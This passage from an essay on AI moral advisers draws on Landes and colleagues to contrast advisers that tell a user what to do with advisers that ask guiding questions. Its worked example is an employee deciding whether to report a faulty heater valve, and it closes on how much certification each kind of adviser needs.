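Landes and colleagues think the adviser's design can prevent much of this. They distinguish deferring to someone from learning for oneself with that person's help. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. An adviser could likewise tell Helen to report the valve, or it could ask her who buys the heaters and what she would want the manager to do if one were in her daughter's bedroom. Answering takes her through something like Hume's procedure, and the disapproval she then feels is her own.

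Landes and colleagues acknowledge that questions can steer people as firmly as orders, so a designer who prefers questions still has to decide which ones the system asks. Asking questions can also take too long. If the heaters are already in people's homes, the adviser should tell Helen plainly to report the fault today.

Where there is time, though, an adviser that helps Helen to see the reasons needs much less certification than one she is meant to obey. Landes and colleagues point out that even a joke can teach us something if it makes us check our work and find a mistake. Helen can find out for herself whether families use the heaters in bedrooms, even if she doesn't know whether the adviser is a true judge. But the company that asks for a verdict on her needs the tests, because it may never meet her or her customers and so has to rely on the system.
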